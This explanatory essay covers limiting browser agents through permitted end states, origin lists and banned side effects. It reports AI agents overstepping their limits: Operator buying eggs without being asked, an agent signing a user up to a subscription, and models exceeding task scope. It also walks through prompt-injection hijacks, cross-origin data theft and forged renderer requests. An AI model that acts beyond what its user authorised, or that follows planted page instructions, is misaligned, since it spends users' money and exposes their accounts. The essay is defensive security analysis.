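# Constraining browser agents by specifying permitted outcomes, origins and side effects

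## How browser agents act, and three ways to limit them

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user by reading and operating web pages. It clicks, types and navigates, often in accounts the user is already logged in to. Commercial examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Google's Chrome with Gemini.

A browser agent can do nearly anything on the web that its user can do, and an organisation that finds this too risky can ban it. A narrower remedy is a specification, a machine-checkable statement of what the agent may and may not bring about in one task. Software outside the AI model enforces it. This applies least privilege, an old principle of computer security that a program should get only the permissions its task needs. A specification can limit the states in which a task may end, the websites the agent may read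 or act on, and the other changes it may cause. One of these limits alone is not enough because of how browser agents work and how they go wrong.

### The agent loop

Take a user who asks for a coffee maker under $50 from a named shop, with the address https://shop.example. The agent that gets this request has two parts. A language model chooses the actions, and a program around it, which developers call the harness, performs them. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a 2026 guide for developers, sets out the exchange between the two in five steps:

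1. The harness sends the model the user's task.
2. The model replies with one or more actions. Its first reply often just asks for a screenshot.
3. The harness performs the actions in order.
4. The harness captures the updated screen and sends it back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns no more actions. What it returns then is its answer to the user.

The model can choose from nine actions: click, double-click, scroll, type, press a key, drag, move the pointer, wait and take a screenshot. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle for agents that can also go straight to a web address. To search the shop, the model might return a click 405 pixels across and 157 down, followed by the text "coffee maker".

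Some harnesses send a text outline of the page instead of screenshots, and others send both. They build the outline from the browser's internal tree of page elements. *SPIDES* (2026), a proposed defence against prompt injection, covers agents that read the page as text. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), the loop ends when the task is complete, when the agent cannot make progress, or when it decides to stop. The basic loop does not test whether the result is what the user wanted.

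The model does not act on the browser directly. *WebFovea* (2026) describes an agent that can affect the browser only through a single function in the harness. That function is a natural place for a check, but the coordinates of a click do not show whether it will open an email or delete it. Security researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap. An approval step designed for single clicks is also a poor fit for newer models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short scripts, so that one reply can combine many actions with loops and conditions.

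### Origins and the same-origin policy

Browsers already limit what websites can do to one another, and the unit they use is the origin: the combination of scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number in a page's address. Under the internet standard that defines the term, Barth (2011), in *The Web Origin Concept*, two addresses share an origin only if all three parts match. Compare four addresses with the shop's page at https://shop.example/coffee:

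| Address | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| https://shop.example/cart | Yes | Only the path differs |
| https://shop.example:443/account | Yes | 443 is the port that https uses by default |
| http://shop.example/coffee | No | The scheme differs |
| https://help.shop.example/ | No | The host name differs |

The distinction in the third row matters because an attacker on the network can tamper with a page sent over unencrypted http. If browsers treated that page and its https version as the same origin, the tampered page could access the protected one.

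The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops scripts from one origin reading or changing another origin's content. In an example from the current HTML standard, WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, a bank's website tries to examine a charity's page and the browser raises a security error. The policy generally forbids reading across origins, but a page may still send information to another origin, display its images and run its scripts.

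It also offers no protection inside an origin. Barth warns designers of web features against granting a privilege to one page but not another of the same origin, because the browser does not isolate the two and the second can usually get the privilege through the first. This matters for anyone who writes a list of permitted websites, because an entry for https://shop.example admits the product pages, customer reviews, checkout and account settings together.

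Browser agents fall outside the policy for a different reason. When a script requests data, the browser compares the script's origin with the data's origin, but an agent is not a script on any page. Suppose the user has webmail open in one tab and the shop in another. The agent reads the mail, and the text enters its interaction history, the record that gives the model context at each later step. The agent then types some of that text into a form on the shop's page. The browser cannot distinguish this from a person copying text in one tab and pasting it in another, which the policy has always allowed.

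Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, argue that the reason for allowing copy and paste between websites no longer holds when an agent does it. A person who copies and pastes knows about the transfer and has authorised it, whereas an agent may transfer data unasked. Data can also leak without an attacker. In one of their examples, a page embeds a frame from another website, and the user asks the agent to summarise the page and write the summary into a text box on it. The agent includes the frame's contents in the summary, so the outer page receives data that its own scripts could not have read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven commercial browsers and carried out a full cross-origin theft on one.

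### Ambient authority and prompt injection

When a user logs in to a shop, the shop's server typically gives the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser attaches to its later requests. The server treats any request with that cookie as coming from the user. An agent running in the same browser therefore has the user's powers on every website where the user is logged in, though nobody granted it those powers for its task. This is called ambient authority. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in January 2026, describes attacks on several browsers that automatically send the user's cookies with the agent's requests.

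Prompt injection is text, placed in content the agent reads, that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the user's request and the page's content both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which to obey. In a harmless example from Trail of Bits, researchers put an invented piece of history and a made-up policy about which sources to believe into an online document, and the agent then claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon.

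A wrong answer about Gagarin does the user little harm. But in a logged-in browser, the same technique can make the agent act, and the damage depends on how much authority the session carries. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, describes such an agent as a confused deputy, an established term for a program that gets its authority from one party and the name of the thing to act on from another. Here the authority comes from the login session and the target comes from the page, and nothing checks whether that authority should be used on that target.

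### Three sources of harm

The most ordinary harm comes from an agent's mistakes. In February 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. By Fowler's account in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the agent found some for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. It then switched to the delivery service Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19, plus a $3 tip and a $3 priority fee. Fowler had not asked it to buy anything, and learned of the purchase from a credit card alert. The database's summary, *Incident 1028*, lists the charge as $31.43. OpenAI had said the agent would ask before any purchase, and the company acknowledged that this safeguard failed.

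Mistakes can also be purely mechanical, so a model can choose the right button and still buy the wrong coffee maker. *WebFovea* identifies four requirements for a step in the loop to succeed: the harness must parse the model's reply correctly, perform the intended action, report what happened, and show the model what it needs to see.

When an agent is hijacked, someone else is directing it. Hossen asked agents to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. The page included a two-sentence note saying that the work could not proceed until someone cleared an access review, and suggesting the default option. The agents followed the link and approved a third party's access to the user's account. In a second scenario, the page led them to register an outside address to receive the account's billing events. The unauthorised action went through in all 73 runs across both scenarios,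 and in none of the 92 runs that used a benign note instead.

Those figures come from a test server with no login step or second confirmation, and from two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, that are weaker than the best now available. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, so attacks would probably succeed less often against a current frontier model. The more relevant finding for specifications is that stating a limit to the model evidently does not enforce it. When Hossen added an instruction that only the user's task could authorise an approval, 7 of 10 attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still succeeded.

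The remaining source of harm, which requires neither an error nor an attacker, is that an agent may understand the goal but pursue it by means the user would not accept. Say the shop's cheapest coffee maker costs $54, and the shop takes 10 per cent off for anyone who signs up for monthly coffee deliveries. The agent signs the user up, which lowers the price to $48.60 and literally satisfies the request. Developers see behaviour of this general kind. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noted some increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", though not to a level that affected its decision to release the model.

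More recent models may be better. For its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI built the evaluation in response to a security incident, so it is only indirect evidence about shopping, and GPT-6 Astra could still exceed its scope on websites the test did not cover.

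These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. The agent that bought the eggs might have misread the request or been overzealous, and Fowler had no way to know which. In its published guidelines for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) groups misalignment, misunderstanding the task and being misled by a third party under "misaligned goals", and lists execution errors separately. The cause matters less for a specification than for training a model, because an $80 order breaks a $50 limit whether the agent misread the price, obeyed a planted instruction or decided on its own to buy a better machine.

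A specification drawn from the user's request protects much less against a user who wants to do harm, because that user would ask for the harmful outcome. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* also listed harmful users as a risk in January 2025.

### The coffee-maker specification

Here is the specification for the coffee maker in plain words.

- Origins: the agent may read and act on https://shop.example, and on no other origin.
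- Permitted end state: the shop holds one new order from this user, for a coffee maker, at a total of $50 or less, for delivery to the address already saved in the account.
- Prohibited side effects: no subscription, no change of address, no reading of email.

The closest published rule is from Meng and colleagues, whose example agent may check out on Amazon only if the total is below $50. That rule covers part of the second line. The rest is included because each line allows actions that another blocks.

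An origin limit would have stopped the egg agent when it left one shop for another. The specified end state rules out purchases that an origin limit would allow, such as three coffee makers or a $400 espresso machine from the permitted shop.

However, an agent could meet the literal description of the end state and still send the parcel to a stranger. Suppose that text planted in a customer review gets the agent to replace the saved address before placing the order. The shop then holds one order for a coffee maker, at $48, going to the saved address, which is now the stranger's. The ban on changing the address rules this out. The ban on subscriptions rules out the $54 machine with its monthly coffee, where the order itself also looks fine.

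The ban on reading email starts to matter once somebody adds the user's mail site to the list of permitted origins, for instance because the shop sends its login codes by email. Until then, the agent isn't allowed to visit that site anyway. The ban is also slightly different from the others in its group, because reading a message need not change anything, and the harm comes from what the agent might later do with the contents.

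Developers can already write small specifications like this one. OpenAI's current guide includes a sample program in which an agent makes a visitor badge for someone called Mira. The harness blocks all of the page's network requests, lets the agent only type that name and press one button, and checks that the page reads "Badge ready: Mira" before it reports success. In a few dozen lines of code, the sample restricts where the agent can go, what it can change and how the task must end. It can be that short because the developer also wrote the page and knew in advance what every control on it did, which someone buying a coffee maker from a real shop would not know.

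## Outright bans on browser agents and what they cost

The developer who wrote the badge program knew what every control on the page did. An organisation without that knowledge can still bar agents from the page entirely. Employers ban agents from staff computers, websites block visiting agents, and companies that sell agents block their own products from some kinds of site.

### Employers

In December 2025 Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, recommended that organisations block AI browsers. The advice is titled *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, and Information Security Buzz names Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts among the analysts behind it. The recommended period was fairly open-ended, as the firm told security chiefs to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future", according to a passage in Thurrott's *Gartner*. Gartner's definition of an AI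 browser also includes a sidebar that summarises the page on screen, so a company that follows the advice loses the summaries as well as the agent.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, the analysts' general complaint was that default settings put user experience ahead of security. They worried that a prompt injection could hijack the agent, that a phishing site could trick it into handing over the user's credentials, and that bad reasoning could lead it to make an expensive wrong purchase for the company. They also worried that employees might tell the browser to complete their cybersecurity training for them.

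A specification could deal with much of this. A list of permitted origins keeps the agent off most phishing sites and the training site, and a spending limit limits the cost of a wrong purchase. A specification does less to prevent another of Gartner's concerns, that data leaks to cloud systems. A model that runs on the vendor's servers has to receive a page before acting on it, so even an agent that makes no mistakes sends the vendor whatever it reads. Models reason better now than they did a year ago, when Gartner gave this advice, but better reasoning doesn't prevent this leak.

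How an employer blocks a browser agent depends on the product. Comet and ChatGPT Atlas are separate browsers, so the employer can stop staff from installing them. Claude for Chrome is an extension, which an administrator can block through a Chrome policy called ExtensionInstallBlocklist. Gemini is built into Chrome, so the administrator has to switch off a feature and trust that the switch works. Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reports an allegation, so far unproven, that a similar switch in Comet, for access to browsing history, was ineffective.

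### Websites: Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has tried most of the ways a website can keep AI companies out. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) describes how Amazon added six more AI crawlers to its robots.txt in August 2025. This public file lists the bots a site wants to stay away, but a bot can ignore it.

Amazon's terms of service require shopping agents to identify themselves and stay on the public part of the site, according to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. An agent can identify itself through the user-agent string, a line of text in each web request that names the software making it. Amazon said Perplexity's agent, the Assistant, met neither requirement. The agent worked inside customers' password-protected accounts, and Amazon said it could not tell the agent's activity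 from a person's.

Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025. Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. On 31 October, Kaba (2025), a lawyer for Amazon, accused Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* of having "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

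The first issue in the case was whether a customer's permission is enough to let Perplexity's agents into an Amazon account when Amazon has refused its own. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that it probably was not. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, requiring Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon accounts and delete the customer data they had collected there. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it first, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

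On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction after considering a different question, which was who had accessed Amazon's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The statute punishes a person who gains unauthorised access, and the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user was the one who had accessed Amazon.

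The judges also worried that, under Amazon's theory, Perplexity's users might be criminally liable for helping it break into Amazon. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the judges found the alleged damage to the shopping experience abstract and the evidence of security risk limited.

The decision has limits. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly, could still fall under the hacking laws. OpenAI's Operator ran its browser on OpenAI's servers, so it would probably have been a harder case. The court also left contract claims open, writing in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

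Amazon has since taken that route. On 10 September, the appeals court refused to change its ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the judges. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had just blocked another agent, Meta's Muse, whose users began to see a popup about an "unauthorized AI agent". Other marketplaces have bans too. eBay has prohibited bots that place orders without human review since February 2026, according to Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools*.

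### Vendors

Agent companies block some sites and tasks themselves. When Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it blocked the agent from categories of sites it considered high-risk, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. OpenAI trained Operator to decline banking transactions. Anthropic's block is closer to a specification, because software can check an address against a list even if an attacker has manipulated the model, whereas training only makes a refusal more likely.

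Blocking sites by category is a blunt approach. A block on financial services stops an agent from emptying a bank account, but also from comparing savings rates on a bank's public pages. A user who would accept the risk on one site needs finer control, such as the ability to set permissions for each site.

A website can also ask a vendor to impose the ban for it. Amazon asked Meta to take its store out of Muse, and Meta declined.

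### The case for a ban

"Browser agents aren't ready for the public," David Kohlbrenner said in the University of Washington's announcement of attack tests on seven browsers, which Kohlbrenner led with Franziska Roesner. Kohlbrenner thinks even a fairly savvy user should not trust an agent in a browser that holds the user's credentials. Roesner called making the browsers safe "still an open question". Firefox AI Mode, the least risky product they tested, was also the most limited.

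That is good evidence against giving an agent a fully logged-in browser. It is weaker evidence for banning agents altogether, because the team also found that browsers granting fewer permissions were generally safer, and a specification is one way to grant fewer. The team presented its results in April 2026, and newer models are harder to fool, but they still receive content from another website's frame if the browser passes it to them.

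An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and said that they should respect a business's decision not to take part. Amazon also objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon has a commercial motive too, because agents skip the personalised parts of its shopping pages. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon's commercial motive doesn't make its security objections wrong, though the Ninth Circuit was unconvinced by the ones it heard about Comet.

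Bans are also easier to write and enforce than specifications, regardless of a product's merits. Nobody has to describe the task, and the semantic gap matters much less, because an enforcer that refuses every click need not know which click deletes an email. Compliance is also easy to check. An employer can search its network logs for connections to Perplexity's servers, and a single agent session is a violation. To check compliance with a specification, an auditor would have to establish what each session did.

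### What a ban costs

The most obvious drawback of a ban is losing the work that agents would have done. A ban stops an agent from buying the $48 coffee maker as well as the $400 espresso machine. The Ninth Circuit gave this loss some weight when it wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

A ban can also push people towards agents that nobody supervises. An employee can run an agent on a personal laptop and log in to a work account without leaving anything in the employer's network logs. Gartner's worry that staff will have agents complete their security training suggests that some would have a motive to do this. The employer then faces the original risk but is less likely to notice when something goes wrong.

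Website bans have a more basic weakness: they only work if the site can recognise an agent. Comet's requests come from the customer's own browser, with the customer's cookies. The screenshots and instructions that would reveal the agent pass between the customer and Perplexity, where Amazon cannot see them. An employer that runs the network is much better placed to detect that traffic.

Asking agents to identify themselves helps only as long as their vendors have a reason to comply. If a site blocks every agent that identifies itself, honest vendors lose access while vendors that don't disclose their agents keep it. Allowing identified agents limited access would give vendors some reason to disclose them.

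Enforcing the ban through contracts shifts the burden to users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, warns that people could face serious legal risk if they don't check that they're allowed to use every service they visit. He grants that website operators need some power to refuse visitors to fend off attacks, but expects them to claim more than they need.

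### A ban as an empty specification

Write A(*o*) for the set of things an agent may do on an origin *o*, with reading included. The coffee-maker specification makes A(*o*) a small set for https://shop.example and empty for every other origin. An employer's total ban makes it empty everywhere. Website and vendor bans empty it for part of the web:

| Who imposes the ban | Where A(*o*) is empty | Usual way around it |
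|---|---|---|
| Employer | Every origin | A personal device |
| Website | Its own origin | An agent that looks like a person |
| Vendor | Every origin in a category | Another vendor's agent |

An outright ban makes the set of permitted actions empty. The set of permitted end states cannot be empty, because an agent that does nothing still leaves the accounts in some state. With no permitted actions, the agent can only leave the accounts in their starting state, so it causes no side effects but fails every task that requires a change.

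Some rules that people call bans actually specify what agents may do. Amazon's terms allow agents on public pages, and eBay's rule, as reported, depends on whether a person reviews the order. Amazon's rule would be hard to write as a list of permitted origins, since a product page and an account page can share the same origin.

When several parties set limits, an agent may do only what all of them allow. If the user's specification permits a purchase on Amazon but Amazon doesn't allow agents to buy anything, the agent may not make the purchase. But the user's software enforces only the user's limits, so it will let the purchase through unless someone has added Amazon's rule to it.

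Every specification permits at least as much as a ban, so with perfect enforcement a ban is never riskier. But a specification is better on average when *v* − *c* is greater than *p* × *L*, where *v* is the value of a task to the organisation, *c* is the cost of writing and checking its specification, *p* is the chance of a harmful outcome that the specification fails to stop, and *L* is the loss if that happens.

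Suppose an agent saves $5 of staff time on each order and the specification costs $1 per order. If the worst loss is a $400 machine that can't be returned, using the agent with a specification is better than banning it as long as fewer than 1 order in 100 causes that loss. If the agent can reach a payroll account and lose $400,000, the limit is 1 in 100,000. Few organisations could show that they meet it, particularly since a failure rate measured in a year with few attacks is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed.

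The comparison changes if people evade the ban. Suppose an unrestricted agent causes the loss in 1 task in 100, and a specification cuts this to 1 in 1,000. If people respond to the ban by running a tenth of the tasks on unsanctioned agents, there will be as many losses as under the specification, and the organisation will also have given up the other nine tenths of the work.

A specification is therefore the better choice for repeated tasks on familiar sites when a refund or spending cap can limit the losses. A ban makes more sense for rare tasks in accounts where one mistake would be ruinous, provided the organisation controls the computers people would otherwise run the agent on.

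## Limiting which websites an agent may read and act on

The simplest way to relax a total ban on websites is to allow a few of them. An origin set is a list of the origins an agent may read, or read and act on, during one task. In the coffee maker example, the list has one entry, https://shop.example. Browsers already keep track of the origin of everything they load, so software can check an address against the list without interpreting the page. It's harder to decide which origins belong on the list and to make sure the agent can't bypass it.

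### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes in some detail Google's design for a list of permitted origins, called Agent Origin Sets. A model called the planner reads pages and picks the next action, and a gating function decides whether an origin is relevant to the user's task. An attacker may be able to manipulate the planner through the untrusted pages it reads. The gating function receives no untrusted web content, so text planted on a page cannot reach it directly.

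Suppose the user wants the agent to look at a review site, https://reviews.example, before buying the coffee maker. The full design works like this:

1. The planner proposes the review site's origin.
2. The gating function accepts the origin if it is relevant to the task.
3. The origin enters one of two sets, which Chrome tracks for each session. The model may receive content from read-only origins. On read-writable origins, the agent may also click and type. The review site belongs in the read-only set and the shop in the read-writable one.
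4. Chrome withholds everything else from the model. If the review page embeds a frame from an advertising company that is in neither set, the user sees the advert but the model does not.
5. If the planner wants to visit a new origin, Chrome checks its relevance before starting the navigation. The same check applies when a page tries to send the tab to a new origin by itself.
6. If the model writes out a web address, a fixed rule allows it only if the address is already known and public.

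The last rule exists because a web address can carry data. A hijacked agent could add the user's phone number to the end of an attacker's address, and the attacker's server would receive the number as soon as the browser requested the page. An address containing a private phone number is unlikely to be known and public already.

The read-only set limits the damage a hijacked agent can do. The agent can't post on the review site, and it can pass what it has read only to writable origins, in this case the shop. A list of sites does little to prevent harm from moving data between two permitted sites. The user can share other pages with the planner, but the planner still needs the gating function's approval to add an origin.

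Step 5 relies on a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that Chrome uses to vet the agent's actions. Like any model, it can make mistakes. Keeping web content away from it blocks the most obvious attack, but a relevance check presumably has to consider a website's name, which an attacker can choose. For example, https://coffee-maker-deals.example looks relevant to the task no matter who owns it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner noted that it was unclear how Chrome determines relevance or how well the method resists malicious input.

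Some fixed rules help. The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, lists reasons for not letting the agent act on an address, including that it uses a raw IP number instead of a name or that its domain is a lookalike of another. A newly registered coffee domain with an original name would pass both tests.

Small error rates add up over a task. If a task needs *n* origins and the gating function wrongly refuses each with independent probability *f*, the chance of no wrong refusals is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With *f* at 2% and five origins, that is about 90%, so roughly one task in ten has at least one needed origin refused. Repeated attempts also help attackers. If the function wrongly admits 1% of hostile origins, and its errors are again independent, an attacker who gets the planner to propose 50 of them has about a 40% chance of getting at least one admitted. A stricter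 function lowers that chance but interrupts more legitimate tasks.

### What Chrome has released

The first release was simpler than the design. Parker wrote that it tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how users' tasks interacted with the limits before tuning them. Such a release can restrict where the agent clicks and types, but it has no separate list for deciding which frames to hide from the model.

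Google launched the agent as auto browse on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). Roesner and Kohlbrenner were testing browsers at about that time and found that Chrome with Gemini read embedded frames from other origins. This is consistent with Google having released the agent without a read-only set, although the gating function might instead have classified the test frames as relevant.

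By June 2026, parts of the fuller design had appeared in Chromium's source code, including a switch for confirming the agent's navigations to new origins and a log-only mode, in which Chrome has a server validate the navigation but only records the result. Developers often use such a mode to measure how many legitimate tasks a new rule would break. But a switch in the code is weak evidence of what users have, since Google can turn features on for some users and not others.

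In August, Berschadski (2026) told businesses in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome restricts agents to "origins strictly relevant to the immediate task" and prevents a compromised agent from acting on unrelated sites where the user is logged in. The article doesn't mention a separate set of read-only origins, and Google does not appear to have announced one since. On 4 December, McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that Google was extending the agent to a cheaper subscription in the United States and India. Until Google says more, it seems safest to assume that Chrome limits where the agent can act but may not limit everything it can read.

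### Why the enforcement point matters

A developer could enforce an origin list in the agent's tools or in the browser itself. Enforcing it in the tools seems easier, because many harnesses have a navigation tool that takes a web address, and a few lines of code can check that address against the list.

Meng and colleagues tried a block of this kind in a preliminary test for *CELLMATE*, and it did not keep the agent off the site. An agent can reach a page without the navigation tool by clicking a link, picking a search result or submitting a form, and a click at a coordinate includes no address for the tool to check. A script written by the model can do any of these without a separate call to the tool.

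All of these routes end with the browser starting a navigation, and at that point the browser knows the destination, so the browser is a much better place for the check. Chromium's source code describes a component that "throttles navigations in tabs under the control of the actor". The actor is the agent, and a throttle is code that can pause a navigation while the browser checks it.

Even a check in the browser has to deal with several complications.

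**Redirects.** A server can respond to a request by redirecting the browser to another address. Many sites do this when a visitor follows an outgoing link, so an address that begins with https://shop.example may lead to another site. If the software checks only the first address, the agent can leave the permitted site without breaking the rule. The software should check every address in the chain before the browser contacts it, since the request itself may disclose data.

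Sign-in and payment pages often open in pop-up windows. If the list of permitted websites applies only to the tab where the task began, it doesn't cover these windows. Chromium has a setting called kActorBindCreatedTabToTask, on by default, which, judging by its name, attaches newly created tabs to the agent's task. The limit should not apply to tabs that the user opens for other purposes, or the user will soon want to turn it off.

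**Embedded frames.** The address bar shows one origin, but the page may contain frames from a dozen others. To enforce the list on clicks, the browser has to check the origin of the frame under the pointer. To enforce it on reading, the browser has to remove frames from disallowed origins from everything the model receives, including the text outline and the screenshot. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome apparently received frames from other origins only as images, so a filter on the page's text would have missed them.

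Chromium's code includes an option to redact frames from screenshots. By default, it redacts frames from other sites, which is a looser limit than redacting all frames from other origins. The WHATWG HTML standard distinguishes origins from sites. A site generally includes a registered domain and all its subdomains, so https://help.shop.example and https://shop.example are different origins but the same site. A help frame embedded in a shop page would therefore stay visible by default.

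A browser check also doesn't restrict software outside the browser. If the same agent can run commands on the user's computer, it can download a page without opening a tab. The developer then has to apply the same limit to the network connection or stop the agent from running commands.

### Seven browsers on a test site

Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study is the broadest comparison of how commercial products handle these boundaries. They tested the latest stable version of each of the seven browsers on a Mac in late January and early February 2026. They built test pages, hosted them on two domains, and asked each agent about them by hand. The pages contained statements by a fictional Alice about which animals she likes, so an agent's answer showed which pages and frames it had read.

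The tests also covered whether the agents typed into forms, either at the user's request or because the page prompted them to. ChatGPT Atlas appears twice in the results, once with Agent Mode, which lets it operate websites, and once without.

| Product | Reads frames from other origins? | Reads tabs from other origins? | Types text when the user asks? | Types text when the page asks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
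| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in auto browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

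Four of the seven products read frames from other origins. The others, along with Atlas outside Agent Mode, did not read embedded frames, even from the page's own origin. So none of the products used the origin as the boundary for frames. Comet did use it for tabs, reading other tabs only from the same origin. Edge did not read embedded frames but let its agent read every tab, so a limit in one part of a browser is weak evidence of limits in the rest.

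The researchers used Atlas in Agent Mode to steal data in both directions between an embedded frame and the outer page. They found the same preconditions for these attacks in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet, but no working prompt injection. They tried only a simple one, in which the user tells the agent to do what the page says, because they were studying the browsers' architecture rather than looking for clever attacks. Google, Brave and Microsoft acknowledged the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full prompt injection attack.

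An embedded frame attacking the outer page is more worrying than the reverse. Sensitive sites often refuse to load inside other pages, or load there without the user's cookies, so a malicious page that embeds a bank usually gets nothing private. But an advert embedded in a page of private information is already next to the data an attacker wants. An origin set that fully controlled what the model reads would help. If the set excluded the advert's origin, the model would never receive the advert's text and so could not be hijacked by it.

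The study could not always determine whether an agent was unable to do something or had refused. Firefox's agent was clearly unable to read the frames, because the browser shows the user the exact text it sends to the model, and that text left them out. The result for ChatGPT Atlas without Agent Mode was less clear. It sometimes included frame contents in early experiments but later stopped, which suggests that the limit came from the model's training and that a better attack might overcome it.

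Claude for Chrome, an extension with access to every domain, ran its own code inside a frame from another origin when the researchers asked it to. An origin list that covers only navigation would not have prevented this. Near the end of the experiments, Comet correctly named seven animals that Alice liked, using information from pages it had visited earlier. If an agent keeps such memories, content from earlier tasks can still reach the model even when its origin is not on the current list.

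### When a page takes over part of the browser

A browser can enforce an origin list only if an attacker doesn't control the parts that do the checking. *Site Isolation is Dead*, a KAIST-led study by Lee, Keum and colleagues, examines what happens when an attacker controls one of the other parts.

Under site isolation, modern browsers draw the pages of different websites in separate processes, called renderers, so that a hostile page that takes over its own renderer still cannot read pages from other sites. The products in the study similarly kept the agent in more privileged processes, separate from the renderers. But the agent needs the contents of web pages, so its processes and the renderers have to exchange messages.

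The researchers studied two open-source browsers and seven Chrome extensions. The browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, were the only open-source ones they could find that were still in active development. To choose the extensions, they searched the Chrome Web Store for "AI agent" in October 2025, kept those among the first 40 results that met their definition, and added popular ones from GitHub. The most widely used, Sider, had 6 million users. The researchers left out closed-source browsers, which are much harder to analyse, so we can't tell from the results whether Comet or Chrome's own agent has the same weakness.

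The attacks begin after a malicious page has exploited a bug to take over its renderer. In one attack, the renderer sends the agent a forged message that looks like a request from the user. In the other, it reads information the agent has stored, such as past conversations and the keys to its AI service. All nine products were vulnerable. In one demonstration, the attacker retrieved a paper the victim had submitted to a conference and sent phishing emails in the victim's name.

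The researchers counted, on average, at least one Chrome vulnerability every two months that let an attacker run code in a renderer. Taking over a renderer takes skill, and Chrome's automatic updates close known holes quickly. An attacker who succeeds would normally need further bugs to reach other websites, but can instead ask one of these agents to reach them.

A forged request is a particular problem for a list that grows during the task, because the gating function compares each new origin with what the user asked for. If the attacker wrote the request, the user's mail site may look relevant. A list that the user or an employer fixed in advance would resist this attack better, provided that the renderer can't change it. Lee and colleagues recommend that agents verify where each request came from, protect it from tampering, limit which processes can read stored data, and send as little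 information as possible to the renderers.

### The list for the coffee maker

The single entry on the coffee-maker list is enough if the user is already logged in, the shop has the user's card on file, and the shop handles the whole purchase at https://shop.example. Few real purchases are that tidy, and every origin one might add brings other powers with it:

| Additional origin | Why the purchase may need it | What else it allows |
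|---|---|---|
| https://www.shop.example | The shop redirects visitors there | Little, if it is the same shop |
| https://signin.example | The user logs in through another company | Granting other apps access to the user's account |
| https://pay.example | The checkout embeds the payment company's card form | Paying other merchants that use the same company |
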